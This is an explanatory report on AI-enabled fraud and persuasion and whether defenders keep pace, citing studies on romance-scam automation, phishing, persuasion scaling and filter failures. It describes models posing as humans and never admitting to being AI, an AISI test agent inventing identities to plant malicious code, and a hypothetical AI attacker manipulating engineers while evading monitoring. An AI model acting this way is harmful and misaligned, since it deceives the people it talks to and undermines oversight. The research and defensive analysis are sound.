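# Whether defenders with strong AI can keep pace with an AI attacker in persuasion and fraud

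## The two sides, the steps of an attack, and what keeping pace means

AI-enabled fraud and persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to trick people out of money or to change what they believe and how they act. The main tools are large language models, which write and converse in ordinary language, and programs that imitate voices and faces. Criminals use them to write scam messages and keep up conversations with victims, while propagandists use them to run accounts and produce articles. Banks, online platforms, telephone companies and AI companies use much the same technology to find these people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. Because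 the data are limited, arguments about which side is ahead depend heavily on how an attack works and on what "ahead" means.

### Attackers, defenders and targets

Here, an attacker is anyone or anything that tries to deceive or manipulate people with AI, such as a criminal group, a propagandist or an AI system acting on its own. The target is the person whose belief, decision or payment the attacker wants. A defender is anyone or anything that tries to stop the attacker, such as a platform, a bank, a telephone company, an AI company, a public body or software on the target's phone.

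There are usually several defenders, and each sees only part of the attack. An email provider sees the message but not the payment that follows, and the bank handling that payment doesn't see the three weeks of friendly conversation that led to it. The attacker sees nearly all of the attack, including which approaches worked.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, and most of it is honest. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around the target's judgement, for instance by hiding who is speaking, inventing an emergency or feigning affection, instead of offering reasons the target can weigh. Fraud is deception for gain, normally money, and it is a crime. These categories can overlap, as in a romance scam, which uses manipulation to commit fraud. A network of fake citizens arguing for a real policy with true statistics is manipulation but not fraud, and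 the names may be the only false thing in its messages. The distinction matters to defenders because nearly everyone wants a bank to stop a fraudulent transfer, while a platform that removes a political argument may have silenced a real voter. An honest message, payment or adviser wrongly flagged as an attack is a false positive, and the harm it causes differs greatly between fraud and politics.

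For defence, the most important distinction within fraud is between unauthorised and authorised payments. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal takes money without the account holder's consent, as with a stolen card, so the bank has to check whether the person giving the instruction is really the customer. In authorised fraud, known in Britain as authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the account holder sends the money because they believe a lie about where it is going or why. Identity checks don't catch this, because the real customer is making the payment with their own phone and password. The bank would need to know why the customer is paying, and its records give only indirect evidence of that. AI that converses well is most directly useful for authorised fraud, but it also helps with unauthorised fraud, since a criminal can persuade a target to read out a passcode and then empty the account.

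### From message to loss

An attack on many people at once is a chain of steps, and the expected loss is the product of what happens at each:

expected loss = attempts × share reaching a person × compliance rate × share of payments that go through × average sum

The compliance rate is the share of targets who do what the attacker asks. In a hypothetical campaign, a criminal group sends 1,000,000 messages. Filters stop 90% of them, so 100,000 people see one. Of those people, 1,000 (1%) fall for it and try to pay. Banks stop half of the payments, and the other 500 go through at an average of $2,000 each, for a total loss of $1,000,000.

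| Step | Illustrative value | What remains | Defenders who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 messages | AI companies that refuse requests or close accounts; platforms and telephone companies that limit sign-ups and sending |
| Share reaching a person | 10% | 100,000 people | Email providers, platforms and telephone companies that filter messages and calls |
| Compliance rate | 1% | 1,000 attempted payments | The target; public bodies that issue warnings; a warden, meaning a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the target of manipulation |
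| Share of payments that go through | 50% | 500 payments | The bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it |
| Average sum | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | Banks that cap or delay transfers |

The loss is the product of the figures for each step, so halving any one of them halves the loss, and a defender who is weak at one step can make up for it at another. A small change in the percentage of messages a filter blocks can change the loss a lot. Improving the filter from 90% to 99% cuts the share that gets through from 10% to 1%, and the illustrative loss from $1,000,000 to $100,000. An attacker who then pushes the filter back down to 98% doubles the loss to $200,000.

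The steps in the formula are not independent. Filters tend to catch the clumsiest messages, so those that get through are on average more convincing. Suppose a stricter filter halves the share that reaches people, from 10% to 5%, while compliance among the people reached rises from 1% to 1.6%. The loss falls to $800,000, rather than the $500,000 it would have been if compliance had stayed at 1%. An adaptive attacker, who observes a defence and changes tactics in response, widens this difference on purpose. A test of a single defence against a fixed set of old attacks therefore probably overstates how well the defence will work in use.

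The number of attempts can change too, because it depends on whether attacking is profitable. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from a simple economic model of hacking in which nobody launches an attack when the next dollar spent on it brings back less than a dollar. They then add complications such as the threat of prison and the limited supply of skilled people. Their central claim is that human labour has been the bottleneck. Many badly protected companies have stayed safe because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time, and AI removes that protection.

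The reasoning carries over to fraud fairly directly. In the illustrative campaign, each person reached is worth $10 to the criminals on average. If every one of them needed an hour of conversation with a hired scammer at $15 an hour, the campaign would cost $1,500,000 in wages to bring in $1,000,000, and nobody would run it. If software held the same conversations for $1 each, the campaign would clear about $900,000. The attack would become worth making even though the targets were no more gullible and the messages no better. The threshold can also help defenders, because if a defence pushes the return below the criminals' cost, a rational group would abandon the campaign rather than shrink it in proportion.

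When the attacker wants a vote or a belief, the first three steps stay the same, but persistence and action replace the two payment steps. Persistence is the share of people who still hold the new view when the time comes to act, and action is the share of those who act on it. Of the 1,000 people who comply in the example, suppose half still hold the new view on election day and 60% of those vote. That yields 300 votes, which is enough to change the result of a contest with a margin of 200 but not one with a margin of 200,000. Harm from fraud grows with each dollar stolen, while harm to an election can be close to nothing until the result changes.

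Defenders also have fewer chances to stop political manipulation than fraud, and they get far less feedback about whether their defences are working. A bank can refuse or delay a deceived customer's payment, but nobody is in a position to stop a persuaded voter from voting, nor should anyone be. A fraud victim usually notices the missing money eventually and may report it, whereas someone persuaded by a fake account may never learn that anything happened.

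### What counts as keeping pace

"Keeping pace" may mean any of three things. It may mean that total harm, measured by the money lost or the votes and beliefs changed, does not grow from year to year. It may mean that the success share, the fraction of attackers' attempts that succeed, does not grow. Or it may refer to recovery time, in which case a defence keeps pace if it returns losses to their former level soon after each new tactic appears, even though every new tactic works for a while.

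The success share and the total loss can move in opposite directions. In the illustrative campaign, 500 of 1,000,000 attempts succeed, a success share of 0.05%. If AI raises the number of attempts tenfold while better defences halve the success share, there are 2,500 successes and a loss of $5,000,000. A bank could then truthfully report that its defences are twice as good as before, even though losses have quintupled. Conversely, if attackers make a tenth as many attempts as in the original campaign, but tailor each one to its target and make it five times as likely to succeed, they take only $500,000 in total, although each recipient is in more danger than before.

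Whether defenders keep pace depends on how often new tactics arrive as well as how quickly defenders recover from each one. Suppose each new tactic adds $2,000,000 a month to losses until defenders learn to stop it. With four new tactics a year and six weeks to recover from each, the extra loss is $12,000,000 a year. Now suppose AI helps both sides, so that defenders recover in two weeks but attackers introduce a new tactic every month. Treating two weeks as half a month, the extra loss is still $12,000,000 a year, even though defenders recover three times as fast. If attackers introduced two new tactics a month, the loss would double.

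None of the three is the single right measure. Total harm matters most to the public, but it also changes with things unrelated to the contest, such as inflation or how many people bank online, and national fraud totals capture only reported harm. The success share comes closest to measuring the quality of the defence. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires a count of attempts and most failed attempts go unrecorded. Recovery time is the most informative about an adaptive attacker, but it can be measured only from when someone notices a new tactic.

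In theory, defenders might do better as both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone recount a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on the offence-defence balance, which compares how much each side must spend to win. A fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws. When the defender spends little, it has probably missed any flaw the attacker finds, so extra spending on both sides favours the attacker. When the defender spends a great deal, it can plausibly find every flaw, and extra spending favours defence.

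How far this applies to fraud depends on the step. A bank's payment rules are somewhat like software, because the bank can find and close loopholes in them. The result offers defenders little reassurance at the compliance step, because people are not much like software. New customers open their first accounts every year, and no one would want to remove people's willingness to help a relative in trouble.

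### Which side has the better model

Nothing so far specifies how capable each side's AI is. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacker's models and the defender's, and either side may be ahead. Two cases need separate treatment.

In one scenario, the attackers are criminals or propagandists who use whatever models they can get, while defenders can buy the best on the market. Attackers can mainly get either open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, or illicitly resold access to commercial models. A resold model may be as good as the defender's, but it still runs on the maker's computers, so the maker can notice the abuse and cut off access. Nobody can do that with a downloaded model, but it will be somewhat out of date.

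Most measurements put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a common index of test scores to find when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its files came out on 4 November, because the lag of the best open model grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better one. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

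The gap between open and closed models looks greater in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on hacking tests, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

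The measured lag depends on the choice of test about as much as on the choice of subject. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are.

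The trend is not settled either. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, gives two reasons why the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could widen to as much as nine months. These are tighter American controls on advanced chips and new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

These figures measure general ability and hacking, not skill at deceiving people. A model six months behind the best at finding software flaws might match it at writing a plausible message from a bank. The lag still gives a rough warning period. If it is three months, whatever the best public model can do in December will be available to criminals, without supervision, around March; if it is seven, around July. The Decoder reports that AISI drew the same conclusion for hacking, that a shorter lag leaves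 defenders less time to prepare. A criminal who runs everything on a home computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

There is some direct evidence of what attackers use, though it comes from hacking rather than from fraud or persuasion. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets other software send requests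 to a commercial model.) The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, but they were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than a human attacker's. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

So the best evidence on the criminals' side of this case shows attackers gaining from volume and persistence, using models that are not the best available. In the chain, this means more attempts. Some of the NCSC's advice targets the same step. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists limits on how many requests an account can make and measures to slow the creation of new accounts, both of which would also hinder a mass scammer. Hacking and deception overlap more than the separate labels suggest. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem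 many organizations already had’* reports, from the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes. One of these is phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

Defenders who can buy the best models have not necessarily done so. Murphy and Stone separate "leading-edge" organisations, which treat security as essential and can change quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software with few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. An attacker's three-month lag does little to help a defender who is several years behind. A propagandist backed by a government may not lag at all. In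 an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations.

In the other case, the strongest AI is itself the attacker. It deceives people while pursuing a goal of its own, or while taking a harmful route to a goal someone gave it. This has already happened on a small scale. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with some cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious run, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. AISI, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described this as the first deception of such severity that it had seen aimed "at a real person, unprompted, in the real world".

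When the attacker is itself an AI system, the defenders are almost by definition less capable unless they can use an equally strong model, and companies restrict access to their strongest models. Public indices do little to show the size of the gap because, as Raschka cautions, laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. A criminal group needs to send a million messages because each is worth a dollar. An AI system that wanted one engineer to approve one change, or one official to look away, might make only a handful of attempts and put great effort into each, so defences that look for high volume would have little to detect. It would not need to make a profit, so raising the cost of an attack would deter it less. But it would usually depend on computers run by a company, which could monitor it and switch it off, a power nobody has over a criminal's downloaded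 copy. People who worry about superintelligence and their critics disagree most sharply about whether such a system would prevail simply by being more intelligent.

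## What AI adds to fraud and persuasion

AI can raise losses by making attempts cheaper, and so more numerous, or by making each one more likely to succeed. How much the capability gap matters depends on which effect is larger. If attackers benefit mainly from cheaper attempts, they need only a model that is good enough, and being six months behind the frontier matters little. If success depends on how capable the model is, every advance at the frontier makes attacks more dangerous, and whoever has the best model has a real advantage. The evidence that AI makes attempts cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more effective, but both are weaker than some headline figures suggest.

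### Who does the talking in a romance scam

In romance baiting, a stranger befriends or courts the target online for weeks or months, then introduces a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of this fraud comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of these operations between 2022 and 2025, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

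The insiders described an operation organised something like a production line. Workers send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then contact the rest daily, following scripts and playbooks. Once a target trusts them, they hand the target over to senior staff, who take the money, usually after letting the target withdraw a small "profit". In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the opening messages and trust-building, and the other 13% handled the theft, laundering, technology and management.

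The claim that software could take over most of the work is based on that 87%, which is the share of people in a single division whose jobs consist of scripted text conversation. It doesn't measure how many jobs software has taken.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, all of whom said that their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in rough drafts for polishing, translated messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and asked for replies that fitted the chat so far. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. Nobody reported software that ran the whole trust-building stage alone, and the insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access.

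This complicates the earlier comparison between software at $1 a conversation and a hired scammer at $15 an hour, because a syndicate that holds its workers captive has much less to save. Criminals who have no captive workforce and could never have staffed such a scam save the most, so cheap automated conversation may add new attackers before it changes how existing ones operate. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds to automate anyway, because API prices are falling and rented servers don't attract police raids the way a building full of prisoners does. They also expect people to keep handling the final stage, which insiders considered too valuable to trust to a machine.

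### A week with a hidden machine

Replacing the workers with software would make sense only if targets trusted it. To test this, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from one university's community and networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers did not know that an AI was involved. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

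The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary software around the model delayed replies, broke long messages into bursts, added small typing errors, summarised each day's chat for the model to refer back to, and restarted lapsed conversations. Both partners used similar invented personas and the same seven-day plan, which the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

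The AI's compliance rate was 46%, against 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores on standard trust questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies). They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one volunteer called the conversation "almost addictive".

With only 22 participants, however, this result is weak evidence. The two percentages correspond to roughly ten people and four, a difference of about six. The AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the human's from 7% to 39%. Because every volunteer had both partners, a better comparison includes only those who obeyed one and refused the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both,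 it would arise about 18% of the time, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a difference.

More volunteers would not have solved the other problems. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, and some people may have wanted one more than the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, who took part as one of their regular work duties. Scammers in the compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas, so Gressel and colleagues think the human partners probably underperformed real scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

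The experiment supports a more modest claim, that a commercial model with some engineering around it can pass as a friend for a week among people who aren't looking for a machine. Some volunteers had doubts. The agent forgot one person's name and once introduced itself twice, but an apology for being forgetful smoothed things over. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it could also mean that the clues were there all along and a warning would have helped people use them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and open-weight models are months rather than years behind, so criminals can now download a model at least as capable.

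The model makers' safeguards did little to stop the models from posing as people. Gressel and colleagues gave their persona instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model five blunt questions, such as whether it was a bot. They asked each question 20 times. None of the 300 responses disclosed that the model was an AI.

They then tried three content filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Because sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, and specialists in these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. A dialogue counted as flagged if any message set off the filter.

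| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

No filter recognised any of the scams as a scam. The flags on romance-baiting dialogues that account for the 18.8% were all false positives. One filter, for example, mistook an affectionate joke about the target's awkwardness for harassment.

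The test leaves open how well AI could detect romance scams if it read the whole conversation. OpenAI and Google built their two filters to catch abusive language, so the filters missed the crude tax scams as well. Llama Guard does recognise fraud when the text contains threats and demands for payment. But in the weeks before anyone mentions money, a romance scam consists of kind messages, and a filter that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag.

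### Phishing that knows the target

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and criminals have long known that tailoring works. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier research in which using details from the target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. As in hacking, the labour required limited how many people criminals could target this way. A language model can read about a target and write the message in seconds, so in principle a mass campaign can succeed at the same rate as a targeted one.

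It is harder to say how far AI-written messages achieve that, because researchers can't ethically send deceptive mail about people's colleagues and hobbies to their real inboxes. The recent studies instead ask people what they think of a message.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated emails from public Instagram posts and showed a selection to 70 American adults, without mentioning AI. Half the participants saw three AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw three real ones from an industry database. Everyone also saw two genuine business emails as a control. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the real phishing averaged 4.44 and the AI-written phishing 2.75. Participants in the AI group found the phishing slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails, which they rated at 3.11.

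The contrast is large, but the choice of comparison probably exaggerates it. The real phishing emails came from a collection of emails that people had reported, which would leave out any good enough to escape notice. Participants also judged messages about strangers, so they could tell that an email looked personal, but not whether the details were right.

Accuracy matters a good deal. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied facts about their own jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails used only the name of the workplace, while the most detailed added the recipient's name, job title and responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether to open the link, investigate,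 delete the email or report it.

Across 1,436 ratings, each extra level of detail added 2.4 points out of 100 to how convincing the emails seemed and raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. The odds roughly double from the lowest level to the highest, so if 20% of people would open the link in the plainest email, about 34% would open it in the most detailed one. That gain is worthwhile for a criminal, but much smaller than a jump from 16% to 72%. Participants wrote that some details gave the message away as fake, such as a project described wrongly or a request that would never arrive by email in their workplace.

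In the same experiment, as the emails became more personal, people who would not have opened the link reported them less often and deleted them more often. A company learns about a phishing campaign largely from employees' reports, so when people delete a message without reporting it, the attacker has more time to deceive other employees.

Neither study observed real clicks or compared the AI with a skilled human writer who had the same facts. They support the view that AI makes tailored messages cheap to produce and that tailoring helps somewhat, but they don't establish that AI writes more convincing lies than a competent criminal.

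### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable

INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The ratio is appealing because it covers the whole chain, from attempts to average sum. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), the document behind the announcement, calls the figure an estimate and cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, so INTERPOL did not measure the effect itself.

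*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares cryptocurrency scams that visibly paid Chinese-language sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that didn't. Burns Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, told a United States Senate committee that the first group took an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the second group's $719,000.

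These figures are revenues, and the testimony doesn't say what each operation spent on wages, tools and laundering, so we can't calculate profit. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the size of the gang, because a large, well-organised operation is more likely to buy AI tools and would earn more with or without them. By the same method, scams in the testimony that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams. A kit of fake web pages surely doesn't multiply a given gang's income by 688. It is more likely that the gangs that buy kits were already more capable.

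There is also an error in the other direction, which would make the tools look less effective than they are. Many scammers pay for AI by ordinary means that leave no trace on a blockchain, so the group "without" AI includes many who use it. These data can't show which of the two errors is larger.

Scams with visible AI purchases had a median income of $4,838 a day, against $518 for the rest, and averaged 35.1 payments a day, against 3.89. Both figures are about nine times higher, which suggests that the typical payment is roughly the same size in each group, though comparing a median with an average is imprecise. Burns Koven infers that AI both lets scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The payment counts fit the first inference well but neither confirm nor rule out the second, because more people pay whether scammers approach more people or persuade a larger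 share of them.

INTERPOL also describes AI capabilities that let people attempt frauds they previously couldn't. Criminals can buy voices cloned from ten seconds of recorded speech. They can also use generated pictures to convince a family that a relative has been kidnapped, which used to require an actual kidnapping or a very good actor.

### Whether a more capable model persuades better

So far, AI has helped attackers mostly by making fraud and persuasion cheaper. The capability gap matters more if better models are also better at persuasion. The best evidence on that comes from politics, where researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a message without defrauding anyone.

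Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. They then asked 25,982 adults for their opinions, showing some of them a message by a model, some a message by a human researcher and some nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model:

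gain in persuasion = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points of persuasiveness, so returns diminish sharply. In direct comparisons, the strongest commercial models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

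Hackenburg and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that small models were less persuasive because they sometimes wrote nonsense. They scored the messages for emotional and moral language, length, readability and task completion, meaning that the model wrote coherently, kept to the subject and argued for the right side. Only task completion predicted persuasion, and after adjusting for it the advantage of size was no longer statistically significant. The best models already had perfect task completion scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on that measure.

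In a second, larger project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Talking to a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained, somewhat less than the half assumed in the illustrative election campaign.

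The project also measured several influences separately. One was post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, which developers can direct towards a particular skill. Here the researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent that reply.

| What changed | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
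|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue from facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Information about the person (personalisation) | 0.43 |

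Scale helps, but a better prompt increases persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computing power does, and it costs nothing. Choosing among replies raised the persuasive effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers found no reliable relation between scale and persuasion among models that companies had tuned in their own ways.

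Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, and other researchers disagree about its effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. The 81.2% is not the effect of personalisation alone, because the comparison also replaces the human with an AI.

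The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. When models made more claims, the claims were generally less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to argue from evidence cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. This version was also more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 points less accurate. With every favourable condition combined, a model would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

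Fact-checking might help defenders against AI persuasion, but perhaps only until propagandists remove the false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying a great deal quickly, so a propagandist who removed them might lose little persuasive power.

### What a flat curve would mean

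If persuasion levels off, a far stronger model might raise the compliance rate in the illustrative campaign only from 1% to 1.1%. Losses would then rise from $1,000,000 to $1,100,000, and a filter that let through 9% of messages instead of 10% would roughly cancel the increase. If the stronger model instead raised compliance to 5%, losses would reach $5,000,000, and the filter could let through only 2% of messages to cancel the increase. The gap between models is therefore a minor factor at this step if persuasion levels off, but decisive if persuasion keeps rising steeply with model capability.

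More capable models are only slightly more persuasive, and which side this helps depends on which of the two cases set out earlier applies. Where criminals are months behind, it helps them, because their older model persuades almost as well as the best one. Defenders then get little protection from being ahead, at least at the moment when the target decides. If the attacker is itself the most capable AI, defenders benefit, because the attacker's extra intelligence gives it little extra influence over people.

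Experiments with newer models give some reason to think that AI becomes more persuasive as its general capability improves. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven commercial models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. In the first, conversations with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by about 14 points, compared with 6 for a video from an earlier experiment, after adjusting for differences between the participants. The same group had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion with an older model, Claude 3.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially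 more persuasive.

Their data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The improvement appears only when separate experiments are compared, and the campaign videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. Within the experiments, persuasiveness wasn't very closely related to general ability. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a hard expert exam. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. The instruction to argue from facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, though it had worked very well for Hackenburg and colleagues. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another experiment, on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were clearly more persuasive and weak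 ones sometimes hardened the opinions they were trying to change.

These results are easier to reconcile if capability means more than size. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training, which also made the large differences in the conversation experiments. The 8-billion-parameter model showed that a criminal with an open-weight model can copy some of this post-training. Persuasiveness therefore seems to rise only slightly with size alone. It probably rises with overall capability, though this remains uncertain. The newest models in these experiments came out in November 2025, more than a year ago.

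### From nine minutes of politics to months of friendship

An AI's capability could matter either less or more in a romance scam than in a survey about the minimum wage. It could matter less because the stakes are higher. Someone about to send $50,000 has good reason to stop and think, unlike someone changing a survey answer, and even a very eloquent AI may not overcome that caution.

Studies that report the average effect across all participants can understate how useful AI is to scammers, who select their victims. Scam compounds discard most prospects within days to concentrate on people who are lonely, trusting and able to pay. A model that was no better on average but much better at persuading one person in a thousand would look unremarkable in these studies but be very valuable to a criminal.

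The means of influence also differ. Political chatbots persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, while Gressel's volunteers praised an attentive listener who was interested in everything they said. The political experiments personalised messages using someone's age, party and opinions, but months of daily conversation would reveal what a person fears and whom they no longer speak to. We can infer little about the effect of such intimate knowledge from the small effect of personalisation in those experiments.

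Model size stopped mattering for short messages because nearly every decent model could complete the task. Keeping up a false identity for three months is much harder. The model has to remember hundreds of small lies, notice when the target is becoming doubtful and choose the right week to mention money. Gressel's agent needed a separate memory system to manage seven days and still forgot a name. If task completion is what limits persuasion, improvements in models should keep making long deceptions more persuasive well after they stop helping with 200-word messages. No experiment has yet compared weaker and stronger models over such a period, and an ethics board seems unlikely to allow one that lasted for months.

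The closest thing to a test outside politics is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one version they told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and forbade it to deceive. A control group read slanted information cards instead. Participants then made choices, some involving real money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied by topic and country, and the most manipulative conversations were not consistently the most effective. Akbulut and colleagues warn against applying results from one setting to another, so neither reassuring nor alarming results about political messages can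 be assumed to hold elsewhere. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show how much more effective a better one would be.

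## Recognising machine-made messages, voices and video

Even the most persuasive message does no harm if a filter stops it before anyone reads it. A classifier is a program that sorts messages into suspicious and acceptable ones, and it works in much the same way for an email, a phone call or a video.

### From score to decision

The classifier first measures features of the item. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes two common approaches for text. Some detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others learn features from many examples labelled as human or machine writing. Voice detectors learn patterns in the sound, and video detectors usually sample a few frames and look for flaws within them or unnatural changes between them.

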